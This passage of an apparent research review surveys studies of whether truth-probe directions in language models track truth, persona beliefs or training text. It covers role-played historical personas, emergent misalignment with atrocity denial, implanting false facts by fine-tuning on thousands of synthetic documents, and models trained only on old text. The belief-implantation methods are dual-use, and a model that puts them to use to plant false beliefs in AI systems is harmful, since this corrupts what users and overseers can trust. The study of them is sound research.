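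The pattern fits well with a probe that tracks what the writer believes. Someone who believes in chakras would still say that sound cannot travel through a vacuum, so stable scores on general facts do not count against this reading. However, the evidence comes from a small number of conversations, and asking a question may change the role the model plays. Asking whether a language model is conscious is also a poor test of factual knowledge, because people disagree about the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary short questions. When a probe was fitted on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and then left unchanged, its output followed whichever answer the model kept after the user replied.

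### Historical personas

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied whether the same thing happens when a model plays someone from the past. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had a language model write 120 statements in each of several categories. Half of the statements were about the persona's own field and half were about general knowledge of the time. Four of the categories are especially useful here:

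| Category | True? | Do experts accept it today? | Would the persona accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Era-disbelieved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Era-believed | No | No | Yes |
| Era-false | No | No | No |

Era-believed statements are false but were accepted in the persona's time. For Darwin, one example is that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Era-false statements cover similar topics, but Darwin would have known they were wrong. A probe for truth should score both kinds low, while a probe for the persona's beliefs should score the era-believed statements high.

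The researchers tried several ways of creating a persona in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a system prompt, which is a set of instructions at the start of the conversation, describing the character. They also put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. They also used a more thorough method, which we can call character training. Using a short description of the character's outlook, they trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained the model on reflections about itself in the character's voice.

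Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probes on Marks and Tegmark's plain facts. They put the scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones:

(score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false).

After persona fine-tuning, the model identified itself as its persona in 98 percent of its answers to questions about who it was. But the era-believed falsehoods rose by only 0.05 on this scale, to 0.43, while the era-true statements were at 0.86.

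The personas did affect the probe's scores. Scores fell for every category under a system prompt, but for all 15 personas they fell less for era-believed falsehoods than for era-false ones. Part of this gap came from simply having extra text in the prompt. On the probe's original scale, the gap was 0.88 with biographical facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about the wrong people, and about 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts. In the smaller model Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a gap.

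Two behavioural tests, adapted from work on models with implanted facts, measured whether the model would act on a claim it had made in character. In the first, the user objected that many experts disagreed, and a second language model judged whether the original model stood by its claim. In the second, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The table compares the two kinds of persona training with emergent misalignment, a different effect of fine-tuning.

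| | Persona fine-tuning | Character training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement from false (0) towards true (1) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claims defended | 14% | 62% | 56% |
| Later answers consistent with the claim | 35% | 70% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model usually gave up the era's errors when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. It defended 65 percent of era-true statements, so it was not giving in to every objection. Character training made the model far more committed, and it also denied modern discoveries 37.5 percentage points more often.

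The 0.12 for character training calls for some caution. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same figure for how far era-believed statements moved relative to era-false ones at layer 30, and reports 0.20 at layer 56. It also reports that around layer 30, probes fitted on plain text do no better than chance on statements in Llama's chat format. The layer 56 result is therefore safer, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

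### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues produced it in Llama by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 6 percent of open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, up from none before.

The 0.28 figure comes from different statements than the persona results. It is the average for claims that deny historical atrocities and claims that praise the people responsible for them. False statements about everyday facts moved by only 0.01. The comparison shows that the probe's scores can move a long way on some subjects when fine-tuning changes the model's outlook, but it does not show that emergent misalignment makes a model believe in the aether.

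Many of these claims are also value judgements. The claims that the dataset labels false include that Hitler was a visionary leader and that breaking promises is fine when keeping them is inconvenient. Higher scores for such claims might mean that the probe follows what the model's current character approves of. Ying and colleagues' probes, which carried over between facts and ethics, raise the same possibility.

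In behavioural tests, the misaligned models defended false claims in every category, including claims about everyday facts, where probe scores had hardly changed. This may reflect a general tendency to defend any claim, but Llama defended its misaligned falsehoods more often than true statements (56 percent versus 35 percent).

Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between Llama's truth directions before and after emergent misalignment was 0.58, compared with about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning, which was measured at an earlier layer. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe for each fine-tuned model. But a new probe can score badly even when it passes its checks, as Jayabahu showed by giving a single model different system prompts. With one prompt, a new probe scored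 0.080 and an unchanged one scored 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were perfect on the ordinary examples used to check them.

For emergent misalignment, the unchanged probe showed a larger movement on atrocity denial than the new probes did (0.48 instead of 0.29), so the new probes did not create the effect. For character training, the unchanged probe showed a movement of 0.04 at layer 56, compared with 0.20 for the new probes. Adjusting the unchanged probe's scale to the new model restored the effect, which suggests that the movement was real and that the scale had shifted. However, this result depends more on the measurement method than the emergent misalignment result does.

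Another reason for caution is that *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment to be brittle and sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, with little sign of a stable change inside the model. However, Sturgeon and colleagues saw the largest movement on atrocity denial in three different models, and again in one of them after training on insecure computer code.

### Endorsement by an era and truth today

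Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a probe to distinguish false claims that people of a past era believed from false claims they did not. It was right 95 percent of the time, so the model carries information about which false ideas people used to hold. The cosine between the probe's direction and the truth direction was −0.003, no further from zero than expected for two random directions.

Suppose, as in the goldfish example, that activations had one coordinate for truth and one for what people of the era believed. True and false statements about cities would differ on both coordinates, because Darwin also knew that Paris is in France, so the truth direction would again be (2, 2). The direction from era-false to era-believed statements would be (0, 2), and the cosine between the two directions would be about 0.71. The measured cosine was close to zero, so the truth probe does not seem to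 include a general coordinate for the beliefs of past eras.

However, the second probe may simply recognise the vocabulary of superseded science, such as "aether" and "miasma", which statements about cities lack. Ying and colleagues also found that the angle between two directions is an imperfect guide to how probes behave. The average scores are more direct evidence. Without any persona, the truth probe gave era-true statements 0.41, era-believed falsehoods −1.10 and era-false statements −0.97, so having once been widely believed did not raise a false statement's score.

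Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that plausible old errors differ from the simple facts they fitted the probes on. They also placed each statement in the user's part of the conversation, where a probe that tracks the writer's belief would follow the user rather than Darwin. They report that moving the statements to the model's part made no significant difference.

The study therefore separates what a persona believes from what the model treats as true now, but not truth from today's expert consensus. In the table of categories, the columns for truth and for today's experts are identical, so a probe that followed present-day experts would produce the same results as one that followed the truth. The training corpus contains many modern accounts of why scientists gave up the aether, and a model could reject the aether by following those accounts, which a vintage model would not have read.

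### Probes on a persona's own answers

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point out that Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the false statements themselves, and that the model might never have made them. They collected 8,916 answers that three chatbots, including Llama 3.3 70B, had actually written. Half of the answers came from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas who reject established facts. Five of the personas were historical, among them a medieval physician and an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth. The rest included a flat-earther and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

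In the basic test, only the personas give false answers, so a probe could do well by recognising a persona's system prompt. To prevent this, the researchers added a second version that places the assistant's correct answers after the persona's prompt, as if the persona had given them. Many of the eight probes they took from earlier work failed to pick out the false answers, particularly in the second version.

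Three further tests, meant to find the cause, each made truth conflict with one other property. In one, the false answer was the more probable text. In another, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction. In the third, truth conflicted with the writer's belief: the prompt described a persona who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but did not tell the model to state that belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

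The earlier probes failed largely because of their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on correct and incorrect answers that conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better overall than any earlier probe. Like Jayabahu's second probe, it shows that information about the truth is available even when the model outputs the opposite, provided the training examples distinguish truth from other things the probe could track instead.

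They define truth here as the assistant's "default belief", meaning what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. A probe that passes their tests recovers what the model would have said without the persona. They discarded every question on which the default answer was wrong, so the tests cannot show whether the probe would repeat the model's mistakes.

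## What happens when the training text is changed

Researchers can also change the training text without changing the world. For example, they can train a model on thousands of documents that give 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes, when real cakes bake at about 350°F. If a probe then starts to score the higher temperature as true, it tracks the text.

Experiments of this kind suggest that a model can come to represent a false claim as true when many documents assert it and are consistent with one another. Errors that contradict one another partly cancel out, and a falsehood is harder to implant when it conflicts with much of the text the model has already been trained on. All of these findings have exceptions.

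### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it holds, including background and consequences. A language model then produced 40,000 documents set in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, using the next-word loss of the original training. The claims fell into four classes:

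| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
| Earlier news events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

To test how deeply a model held such a claim, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. A model trained on the cake documents had to program a smart oven, for example, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claim directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns.

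Models trained on the documents used most of the false claims in these tasks and defended them when challenged. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B had to reason critically and at length about its answer, it changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

Two other methods did worse. A persuasive system prompt also led Llama to apply a false claim in indirect tasks, but the model often dropped the claim under pressure. Mechanistic editing, which alters the parameters that link a subject to a fact, performed poorly throughout.

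Even after training on the documents, models did not consistently treat the egregious claims as true. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in text containing it. The results for events after the training cutoff are less impressive than they look, because the false versions often seemed plausible to Llama before any training. The researchers had picked surprising real events, and in the false versions those events did not happen.

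### What the truth probes registered

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe to the edited model's activations on 200 ordinary true and false statements. They counted an implantation as successful only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. The documents met this strict standard for most claims outside the egregious class. A truth direction fitted on ordinary statements can therefore track what the training text asserts, even when the text is false.

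The system prompts also did well on this test, but the prompted models abandoned the same claims when challenged. A high score on a truth probe is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep asserting a claim. The high scores are consistent with the probe tracking the writer's belief, since the prompt describes a world in which any sincere speaker would assert the claim.

Slocum and colleagues used a second probe to test whether any direction still separated the implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the implanted true claims to keep the probe from simply detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

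These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including the subtle and egregious ones. They missed every false claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier news. So the most plausible falsehoods became linearly indistinguishable from true statements.

The trace may not be disbelief. One such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how "normal" a text seems, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than web pages do. Training such a probe also requires labelled falsehoods, so a researcher looking for unknown errors in a model would have to train the probe on known errors and hope that the unknown ones leave the same trace.

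### Four incompatible worlds

Slocum and colleagues fitted a new probe to each edited model, so the probe might have adapted to whatever the training changed. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, avoided this by fitting a truth direction on the original Qwen3-32B and leaving it unchanged. They fitted it using plain and negated statements about cities and Spanish translations.

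They then trained four copies of Qwen, each on a different account of why people use AI assistants. In one account most users want to help others, and in another most want to exploit them. In the third, users mainly pursue legitimate personal goals, and in the fourth, they mainly want to finish the task. Each account had its own corpus of 12,358 documents, and all four corpora shared the same tasks, settings and genres. For example, a policy brief about literature reviews appeared in four versions that differed in the researchers' motives.

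The frozen direction scored each model's own world as truer than the other three, and this held when Kumar and colleagues negated the claims. At most one of the four accounts of users' main motive can be right, so at least three of the models gave their highest truth scores to a false account.

This is the clearest evidence in the set that a direction learned from agreed facts can follow the training text where the text departs from the world. It also makes a badly refitted probe an unlikely explanation. The models acted on these accounts too. In a game where players decide how much money to entrust to someone, models trained on the exploitative world sent almost nothing to a person with a record of keeping the money, but about seven of their ten dollars to a random device with the same record.

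The models' descriptions of users changed even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1 percent of the training tokens. But the original corpus probably left people's motives for using chatbots largely unsettled, so the new documents had little to overcome. The experiment does not show that 1 percent would be enough to change a model's output about a well-documented fact, such as Paris being in France.

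### What makes a falsehood resist

Before the false claims were implanted, Llama already gave some of them a higher probability than others when it had to choose between the true and false versions. This probability accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well the implanting worked on most of Slocum and colleagues' measures. The obvious explanation is that the less probable claims contradict more of the other text Llama was trained on. An inverse cube law of gravity contradicts passages about orbits, tides and satellites, whereas a false report about one golfer contradicts a few news stories.

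Resistance weakened as the number of training documents grew. Most claims began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the egregiously false ones kept getting stronger with more.

The model may have resisted the egregious claims because they were false or because they contradicted nearly everything written on the subject, and these results don't show which. To find out, researchers would need to implant a true claim that most of the model's earlier training text contradicts. They could, for example, take a model trained only on text up to 1975 and train it further on documents saying that a bacterium causes ulcers. If it resisted that claim as strongly as Llama resisted the inverse cube law, the resistance would come from the earlier text.

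Warning labels and source attributions affected models' beliefs less than one might expect. Slocum and colleagues placed a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims, although Llama easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no difference. That counts somewhat against the idea that models give extra weight to expert consensus, but the implanted documents all agreed, so the experiment didn't test whether models favour credible sources when sources disagree.

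An instruction to pretend did block the effect. The researchers trained Llama on conversations with a system prompt that labeled the claims false and instructed the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed the prompt, Llama no longer asserted the claims. They suggest the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. This resembles the limited effect of persona fine-tuning on truth probes.

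In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested coherence more directly. They chose 12 facts about recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B clearly preferred the true version, and built two datasets containing the false version of each. One came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other from a model given a story in which the falsehood was true and had consequences. They deleted these prompts before fine-tuning, so they fine-tuned Qwen only on the resulting conversations.

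They measured how far the truth still outranked the falsehood on a truth probe:

(average score of true statements − average score of implanted false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts.

After training on the coherent stories, this margin was below zero for most of the facts, meaning that the truth probe scored the falsehood above the truth. After training on the instructed assertions, the truth more often scored higher, yet every model trained on them stated the falsehood in its answers. A truth probe can therefore give opposite readings for two models that make the same false statement, depending on whether the training text also described a world in which that statement fits.

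Among the models trained on assertions, the margin also predicted misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which were measured without the probe. Models in which the true fact survived more strongly gave more of these answers, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier.

In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five grades from slightly wrong to nonsensical. The worse the training answers were, the worse the probe separated answers of that grade from correct ones. This result fits less well with the idea that conflict with earlier text protects the truth representation, because the nonsensical answers should then have affected it least.

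However, these models still gave the correct answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The probe may have been responding to the kind of answer the model had learned to produce. In Jayabahu's experiment, the probe fitted only on conversations with allies did the same.

### Errors that agree and errors that do not

The implanted documents agreed with one another, whereas many of the errors in ordinary text do not. People who get a sum wrong, for example, rarely all get the same wrong answer.

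Krestnikov compared the two cases by training small networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, every wrong solution contained a random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

The usual test asks whether a model finds the correct solution more probable than one wrong solution, which is too easy. Suppose random errors can take ten forms. A model that only copies frequencies gives 50 percent to the correct solution and 5 percent to each wrong one, so it wins every comparison without preferring correct solutions at all. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

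share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong)).

Copying frequencies now gives the correct solution a share of exactly 50 percent. In a network with 86 million parameters, its share was 59.0 percent against random errors and, counting only solutions of equal length, 49.3 percent against the false rule. The pairwise test would have greatly exaggerated the result for random errors, giving 87.4 percent. Networks with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for correct solutions in this corpus.

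Networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger corpus, gave similar results. The ranges below cover the different network sizes.

| Source of the wrong answers | Share of the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.5–56.8 |
| One false rule | 49.3–50.7 |
| An error that depends on one digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7 |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0 |

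In the third row, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten amounts to add to the correct result, so a network could learn to predict the error. The 474-million-parameter network still gave the correct answer about twice the probability of the wrong answer that the digit selected, so the low share does not mean that it favored the false system. It may only have been less confident in the correct answer.

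Training therefore reduces the share of scattered errors by only a few percentage points. The effect on the final output can be larger, because scattered errors split the probability among different wrong answers. When the 86-million-parameter networks always chose the most probable next token, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of new problems, compared with 35.5 percent for the one trained with a false rule.

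When the errors all followed the same false rule, the network usually preferred the more common solution. It preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of comparisons when 80 percent did. Random errors had much less effect, even in large numbers. When there were four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from frequency alone.

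Krestnikov first explained the asymmetry by compression. A network can store one false rule compactly but has to memorise random errors one by one, so training should favour whichever system of answers is shortest to describe. If so, the share of correct answers should rise as the false rule gains more constants to remember. He tried rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants, and the share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent. It did not rise, so he withdrew the explanation. The deciding factor seems to be whether the network can predict the error from the problem.

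The first of those four figures is also an exception to the main result. The false rule behind it was perfectly consistent, but it made only the first multiplication in a solution wrong and left the remaining steps correct, and models still slightly favored the correct solutions. Consistency is evidently not always enough to make models favor an error as much as the truth.

Networks trained on conflicting text do not always settle on one answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on biographies of invented people that gave conflicting facts, such as two different universities for the same person. The model moved towards a confident answer through most of its layers, then became uncertain in the last few.

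### How a truth direction can form

Krestnikov measured the probabilities of answers, not directions in the activations. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a one-layer network can develop a truth direction in their simplified corpus, where each example contains two statements that are either both correct or both random. Suppose the first statement gives the capital of France and the second will give the capital of Japan. A simplified version of the mechanism runs as follows:

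1. On reading "France", the network recalls the capital it has memorised. It adds a component for Paris to its activations and subtracts one for France.
2. On reading the capital that the text gives, it does the reverse. It subtracts the component for that city and adds one for the country the city belongs to.
3. If the text gives Paris, everything cancels: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0. If the text gives Rome, four components are left over: Paris − France + Italy − Rome.
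4. The network divides the list of activations by its length, a standard step called normalisation. Suppose that every list also has a shared component of size 1, and that each leftover component has size 1 in a dimension of its own. The list has length 1 after a correct statement and √(1 + 4) = 2.24 after a false one. Dividing by the length leaves the shared component at 1 in the first case and shrinks it to 0.45 in the second.
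5. A linear probe can now separate correct from false statements by checking whether the shared component is above, say, 0.7. Before the division it was 1 in both cases.
6. The division also shrinks the component for Tokyo when the network goes on to recall the capital of Japan. After a false first statement, the network is therefore less confident in its memory, which is right in this corpus because the second answer will be random too.

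The network compares what the text states with what it has memorised. It has no other standard of truth.

In the main experiment, 1 percent of the examples had answers drawn at random from 512 possibilities. The network memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of training examples, but the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. With an error rate of 0.1 percent it appeared later. A fully trainable network never developed it when the corpus contained no errors, so this kind of truth direction depends on the training text containing some false statements.

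The mechanism tolerates scattered errors well. If a share ρ of the examples is correct and the rest have answers drawn at random from N possibilities, the frequencies are

correct answer: ρ + (1 − ρ)/N; any particular wrong answer: (1 − ρ)/N.

With 512 possible answers and 90 percent of the examples corrupted, the correct answer still appears 10.2 percent of the time and each wrong one about 0.2 percent, so the correct answer is the natural one to memorise. But if everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, that answer becomes more common than the correct one once the error rate passes 50 percent. The components would then cancel for the false statement, as they would for the claim that stress causes ulcers in a corpus from 1975.

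Ravfogel and colleagues found the expected behaviour in Llama-3-8B, though they do not claim that large models work in exactly this way. The model assigned the correct ending of a third sentence about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations towards "true" raised the probability again. A model that simply imitates an unreliable writer would behave similarly, so these results support the general idea more than the particular mechanism.

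### Groups of reliable writers

In that corpus, the first statement of each example indicates whether the second is reliable. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that real text contains a similar clue, because reliable writers resemble one another. Encyclopedias and news agencies, for example, share a style and agree on many facts. A model could group them into a "truthful persona" and predict that a member of the group will be right even about subjects that member doesn't cover in the training text.

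The researchers tested this with invented authors who wrote arithmetic equations. Each operation had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. In one corpus, some authors used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time for every operation, while others used it at most 20 percent of the time. In another corpus, each author was reliable only for certain operations, so no group of authors was generally reliable.

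Small networks trained on the first corpus gave true answers for a reliable author even on an operation for which the training text had no examples from that author. Networks trained on a corpus without a reliable group did not. In one case, an author had been truthful on all three operations shown in the training text, but the network gave the false answer on the fourth because the most similar author in the corpus was wrong about it. Linear probes that predicted whether an answer would be true also worked better and more consistently when the corpus contained a reliable group.

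The networks computed both the true and the false answer. On the unseen operation, a probe could read the true answer with at least 92 percent accuracy and the false one with at least 79 percent, whichever kind of author the equation came from. Probes for an unrelated answer reached less than 50 percent. The author's reliability therefore seems to determine which answer the network outputs, not which answers it computes.

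Joshi and colleagues found something similar in Alpaca. Fine-tuning it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39 to 74 percent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 percent according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10 percent. The clues in TruthfulQA's wording may account for part of the effect. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error.

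The arithmetic experiment also shows why this mechanism detects agreement rather than truth. The "true" meaning of each operation was chosen at random, so only the pattern of agreement among authors distinguished it from the false one. A consistent group of conspiracy theorists would form a persona just as well. To identify which group is trustworthy, a model would need other evidence, such as text in which one group's predictions come true.

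### Outplaying the training data

A model might do better than anyone whose work it learned from if their scattered errors partly cancel. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained 50-million-parameter networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess between players rated up to a chosen limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 playing against the chess program Stockfish.

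This worked only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position and the other 60 percent split evenly between three blunders. The model then plays the best move 40 percent of the time at T = 1, 57 percent at T = 0.5 and 99.7 percent at T = 0.1. If the 60 percent all make the same blunder, the model still plays the best move 40 percent of the time at T = 1, but less than 2 percent at T = 0.1.

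Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this, assuming that every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays like the average of its sources, so it can't do better than the best of them. It can outperform the best player at a low enough temperature if always choosing the most probable move does better on average than that player. In their games, most of the gain came from a few positions, as one would expect if weak players usually play sensibly but blunder in different places.

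The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data. Stronger players may make fewer scattered errors that can cancel out.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs about invented people and places. The paragraphs were written by simulated experts who each knew only a fraction of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

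The chess and text results both concern a model's outputs. They do not show that the model's truth direction would pick out the same answers, although a direction that marks the most frequent claim as true would.

This kind of pooling fails when people share a misconception, but Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to surpass its sources. It can learn the right answer if the people who know a subject write about it more than the people who don't. Suppose that specialists answer a question correctly 90 percent of the time, everyone else does so 20 percent of the time, and all the wrong answers are the same. If specialists write 10 percent of the passages, only 27 percent of all passages are correct, so the wrong answer is more common. If specialists write 80 percent, 76 percent of all passages are correct.

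In their experiments, models became highly accurate this way even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew. This may help explain why models reject some popular myths, but it would not have helped with ulcers in 1975, when most specialists were also wrong about them.

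## Models trained only on old text

In 1930, most specialists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes and that atomic nuclei contain electrons. Both beliefs were wrong. A better count in 1956 gave 46 chromosomes, and James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. A vintage model whose training text ends in 1930 is trained on the mistaken textbooks but not the corrections. This creates a natural experiment in which expert consensus differs from the truth without researchers having to invent falsehoods, and they can use later science to label the claims correctly.

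Owain Evans named these models in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. He suggested using them to test forecasting and invention, and to measure how surprising an idea such as special relativity was, given everything written before it.

Asking a modern model to answer like someone in 1913 would be much cheaper than training one only on old text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a model examples of period prose generally did not work. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples worked fairly well, but readers could still tell the results from real period text. Newer models are better at style. According to *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for historical language, text that GPT-6 writes in the style of 1884 usually looks no more than four years off, though it tends towards caricature.

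Even when a modern model writes in an older style, it has been trained on text that records how later events turned out. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open model with 20 billion parameters on which of two rival accounts had reinterpreted the existing evidence, in cases such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether. The model was right 87 percent of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers disguised them. Only relativity stayed at 100 percent, because its formula is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed.

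### Talkie and its modern twin

The largest vintage model so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but no larger vintage model seems to have come out by early December.

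In an early attempt to find out how well a vintage model anticipates the future, they gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured its surprise in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ p(description) / length of the description in bytes.

For talkie, surprise rose for events after its 1930 cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with events from Wikipedia in *A Language Model from 1913*. They measured an average of 1.14 bits per byte for events before talkie's cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. A byte is about one letter in English, so the difference is about 47 bits for a 100-letter description. A modern Llama model's surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries.

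The rise in surprise is good evidence that talkie's training text contains little about later events, which the natural experiment requires. It is weak evidence of what talkie treats as true, because surprise measures how probable the text is under the model. A sentence about television or Vietnam would score high on surprise whether or not the event had happened. Comparing real events of the 1950s with invented ones described in the same vocabulary would show whether talkie treats the real ones as more plausible.

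Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the modern web. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes partly from different subject matter and partly from transcription errors. Every text from before 1931 began on paper, and older transcription software makes many mistakes. In their experiments, models trained on the software's raw output learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

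The twin therefore isn't a perfect control. A difference between the two models may come from the date of the text, its topics, or garbled scans.

### How well a cutoff holds

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and several other vintage models what each of 1,744 events was and when it happened. They used Gemini, a modern model, to score the answers. The strict score required the correct year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed score required only the detail. The table gives percentages for versions fine-tuned to answer questions.

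| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

The last column suggests that little later text got into the training data, but it understates the amount because these models also fail to reproduce most of what they were trained on. TypewriterLM gave a correct detail for only a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it did so at the same rate for leaked events, its training text would have to mention about 3 percent (0.6 / 20.3) of the later events. For talkie the figure is just under 2 percent. Some of the correct details may also have been right by chance.

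The known leaks involve specific facts. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list New Deal laws, and give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this leak to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Their filter used one date per source, which for a long-running series can be the year of the first volume.

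Another kind of leakage is harder to filter out. Evans points out that old text carries a "shadow of the future" because people preserve the documents they care about. Libraries are more likely to have kept and scanned the papers of scientists who turned out to be right. A vintage corpus may therefore contain a larger share of correct minority views than readers of the time would have seen, even if every page dates from the period.

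A cutoff also does not give a model the outlook of its final year. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, so a theory that scientists accepted in 1830 and had abandoned by 1900 may still dominate. *Chronologic* cites the historian Benjamin Breen's more general point that training on nineteenth-century text does not necessarily produce a coherent historical point of view. To test whether a model encodes truth or expert consensus, researchers would have to check each claim against the corpus, not just against a historian's account of what people believed in 1913.

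### Classical Chinese models

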